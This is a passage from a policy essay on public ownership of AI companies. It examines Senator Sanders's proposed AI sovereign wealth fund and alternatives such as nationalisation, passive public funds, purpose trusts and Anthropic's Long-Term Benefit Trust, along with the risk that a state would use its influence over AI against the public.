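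A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage and vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, during which the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Both leaders can belong to the president's party, as they did when Sanders introduced the bill, although his office describes the lists as bipartisan.

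With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority of shareholders, but it could not pass a proposal if all the other shareholders opposed it. Shareholders vote on directors and mergers, but seldom on whether to release a model. The commission would therefore influence the technology mostly through the directors it placed on each company's board.

### Whether the fund could sell, and what it would pay

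The bill's clause headed "Preservation of equity interests" provides only that no payout from the fund "shall require the sale or other disposition" of the shares. The bill does not forbid the commission to sell them for another reason, such as a good price. No clause lets citizens sue over a bad sale, and the bill bars any challenge to the fund's directors on the ground that they advanced its official goals. A later Congress could also repeal the act and sell all the shares. The bill calls the fund a "trust fund", which in federal budgeting is mostly a label for money that a law sets aside for a purpose, and Congress can change the purpose.

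The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for roughly 340 million people, so the claim is correct by a small margin. The payment would drop below $1,000 if the fund were worth less than $6.8 trillion. These payments would also use up the whole 5 per cent, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill mentions.

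It is less clear where the cash would come from. If the commission kept all its shares, the companies would have to pay it $350 billion a year in dividends and pay the same amount to the private owners of the other half, for a total of $700 billion. Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Asked about this, Sanders said "We will see what happens", and added that the public could not lose money on stock it had not bought. The government would pay nothing, but many Americans own some of these companies through their pensions and would lose half of that stake. The $7 trillion estimate also uses share prices from before the companies had a half-owner with goals other than profit.

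The bill only authorises Congress to pay out the 5 per cent, so legislators would still have to approve the money each year. The bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a model, but in 2016 Alaska's governor cut that fund's dividend by about half. A state senator sued, and Alaska's highest court ruled that residents had no right to a dividend that the legislature had not appropriated. Alaska's constitution does protect the fund's principal for later residents, a security that Sanders's bill would not give later Americans.

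Later generations also have an interest in both the value of the shares and the control that comes with them, and these interests conflict. A prudent private trustee would not keep $7 trillion in one industry, and would sell some AI shares to buy shares in other industries. But every sale would reduce the public's votes in AI companies. The bill does not settle whether the commission should protect the shares' value, as a private trustee would, or the public's control, as the trustee of a harbour would.

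Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

### Money without votes, and companies run by the state

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share the senator's goals but dislike his method. A government that owns half of a company gains when the company does, so it has a reason to weaken regulation and suppress competitors. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies in which it holds large stakes has held back its climate policy. They would instead raise the money through taxes and shape the technology by building public models to compete with private ones. They cite Apertus, a model built by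 Swiss public institutions, but concede that it cannot match the best American models.

S. Yash Kalash, in Tech Policy Press, proposes removing most of the government's power as a shareholder to address the same conflict of interest. A separate public fund would hold small stakes, perhaps 1 to 5 per cent, in companies that benefit from public computing, contracts or energy. The fund's votes would be limited or suspended, and it would either have no board seats or give them to independent people with a narrow financial role. The government could not use its stake to influence what a model says. Companies would get no bailout and no protection from competition law.

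This plan reduces the risk of political interference, but it is almost the opposite of a public trust. Illinois was to receive a share of the railroad's income from the Chicago harbour, but that did not resolve Justice Field's objection about control. Kalash could reply, as Justice Shiras did, that the state would still make the laws.

In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) went much further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They proposed turning the two companies into government agencies if investors lost faith in them. Public laboratories would develop the models under Congress's oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. This is consistent with their objection in June, since an agency has no share price to protect. But investors have not lost faith in Anthropic at present. The company sold shares to the public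 in November and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The shares closed above their offer price on 20 November.

Nationalisation would give the state the most control of any of these plans, but it would not by itself stop the state from later selling what it acquired. Congress created Conrail from bankrupt railways in the 1970s, and the government sold it to investors in 1987. That may have been sensible for a railway, but keeping a public laboratory's model weights in public hands permanently would require a separate rule against selling them.

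### Trusts for a purpose

The economist Peter Dorman doubts that a large federal stake would serve the public while the very rich have so much political power. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), he proposes placing AI under purpose trusts, which exist to pursue an aim rather than to benefit named people. One such trust has held all the voting shares of the clothing company Patagonia since 2022. Dorman's plan would allow many trusts with different priorities, so no single government or board would decide what AI is for.

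That variety is the plan's main attraction, and it would make AI harder for one president to capture. Purpose trusts are usually weak on enforcement because they have no beneficiary who can go to court, as a granddaughter can over her grandmother's trust, so the law or the trust's founding document has to name an enforcer. Giving that role to the public would bring an AI trust much closer to the trust over Mono Lake, where anyone may sue.

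Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form left directors accountable only to shareholders, so Anthropic gave an outside trust the power to elect some of them. The trust now holds a single special share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports from the company's October 2026 filing that this share elects a majority of the board, has no expiry date and carries no right to profits. Another single share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, has 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

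Anthropic's trust has five seats, four of which were occupied when the company filed for its IPO. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They could replace directors who allowed a reckless release, but they could not stop the release themselves.

It is hard to establish who can amend the trust, because the agreement that governs it was not public before the filing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter at that time that let shareholders override the trust, and suspected that any such power was in the agreement. AI Lab Watch had earlier concluded, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. If doing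 so takes a large majority of votes, and the founders' special share counts toward that majority, nobody could now do it without the founders. This would protect the trust from impatient investors but make it more dependent on the seven founders.

Under the design Anthropic described in 2023, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. The company's mission to benefit humanity does not give members of the public a right to enforce the trust.

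| Plan | Could the owner sell? | Who may sue the trustee or owner? | What protects later generations? | Who controls the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill | Yes, though payouts may not force a sale | The bill gives citizens no right to sue | A 5 per cent payout rule that Congress can change | Companies, with the commission holding half the votes |
| Nationalised laboratories | Yes, unless Congress forbids it | Whoever existing law allows to sue an agency | Whatever Congress adds | Government agencies |
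| Passive public fund | Probably, like most investment funds | The plan relies on regulators and ordinary law | A fund separate from the general budget | Companies |
| Purpose trusts | It depends on the founding document | An enforcer whom the law or document names | The purpose, if it includes them | Trustees, if they hold the votes |
| Anthropic's trust | The company can sell access to its models | The company and large, long-standing stockholders, under the 2023 design | A long-term mission | Managers, under a board whose majority the trust elects |

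### The case for keeping the state out

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, rejects every form of government ownership, including small stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches succeed, and that companies would focus on pleasing them. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to equate the public's interest with that of existing companies.

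Kahn's warning applies well to a commission that would own half of every large AI company and need their dividends. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* adds that federal directors with identical goals would sit on the boards of rival companies. Senator Sanders's bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but it is hard to see how a court would distinguish coordination from seven people voting for the same goals at every company.

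Thierer also expects state ownership to slow innovation. This objection is weaker against the senator, who says the public must be able to "slow it down", because some delay is a benefit to people who think AI is advancing too fast.

Vikram Khanna (2026), a columnist in Singapore, is more willing to concede part of the case for nationalisation. His *Who should own AI?* responds to two economists who compared AI with nuclear technology. He thinks their argument has some force for frontier models, little for chips and data centres, and least for the thousands of small companies that build applications. Senator Sanders's bill is open to the same objection, because owning half of a robot maker would not help control a model that can break into hospital computers.

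Khanna adds that a state can fence off a reactor but not software already on millions of laptops. That is true of models people can download, but less true of the most capable ones, which their makers run on their own computers and sometimes do not release.

Khanna would have the state act as a referee that sets rules and provides places to test new tools. If the state also owned a large share of the companies it regulates, it would have an obvious conflict of interest. That is a good argument against a large public stake, but not against every public trust. Under a sovereign trust, the state could supervise models it does not own, much as Khanna wants, but it would also have a duty to keep doing so.

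### A trustee that uses AI against the public

Thierer's most serious objection is that officials might use their influence to control the output of AI models. A government gains more from this control as more people rely on the models for information. He gives two examples of officials putting pressure on companies. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war with Iran.

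The steel plant is weak evidence of abuse, since keeping jobs in Illinois is the kind of result Senator Sanders wants from his commission. The threat to broadcasters is more worrying, especially for supporters of a public trust, because the law lets the government license the airwaves so that they serve the public. But the chairman was using a regulator's power, not an owner's. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* recounts how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not own any of Anthropic either. Keeping the state from owning AI companies therefore does not prevent it from pressuring them.

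Ownership would still make the danger worse by weakening a company's ability to refuse. If the senator's bill had been law in February, directors chosen by a commission of presidential appointees would have sat on Anthropic's board during that dispute. Under the bill, these directors must promote "public safety", among other goals, but privacy and free speech are not listed. A director who favoured surveillance could argue that it served public safety and claim the bill's protection from legal challenge. One of the seven commissioners must have experience in privacy, but the other six could outvote that person.

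Supporters of public ownership answer that private control leaves the public with even less say. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, ask whether people will have any influence over how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They also criticise the Trump administration for taking a 10 per cent stake in Intel with almost no public discussion. Their argument is a good reason to give the public a say, but a government stake does that only if voters can see how officials use it and can correct them.

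The public trust doctrine offers limited help against a state that uses AI to spy on the public. Its leading cases involve states that gave something valuable away or let it deteriorate, and a traditional trust resource such as a lake is of little use for surveillance. A duty of loyalty would forbid a trustee to use AI against the public, but people who do not know that AI was used to single them out cannot sue the trustee.

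A trust over AI would therefore need protections that a harbour does not. Kalash proposes one of them, keeping the public's shares away from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. Senator Sanders's bill provides part of another by requiring the commission to publish its shareholder votes every quarter. Those votes would not show how the police or the army used a model. To find that out, an independent body would need access to the government's records of use, and the people affected would need a right to sue.
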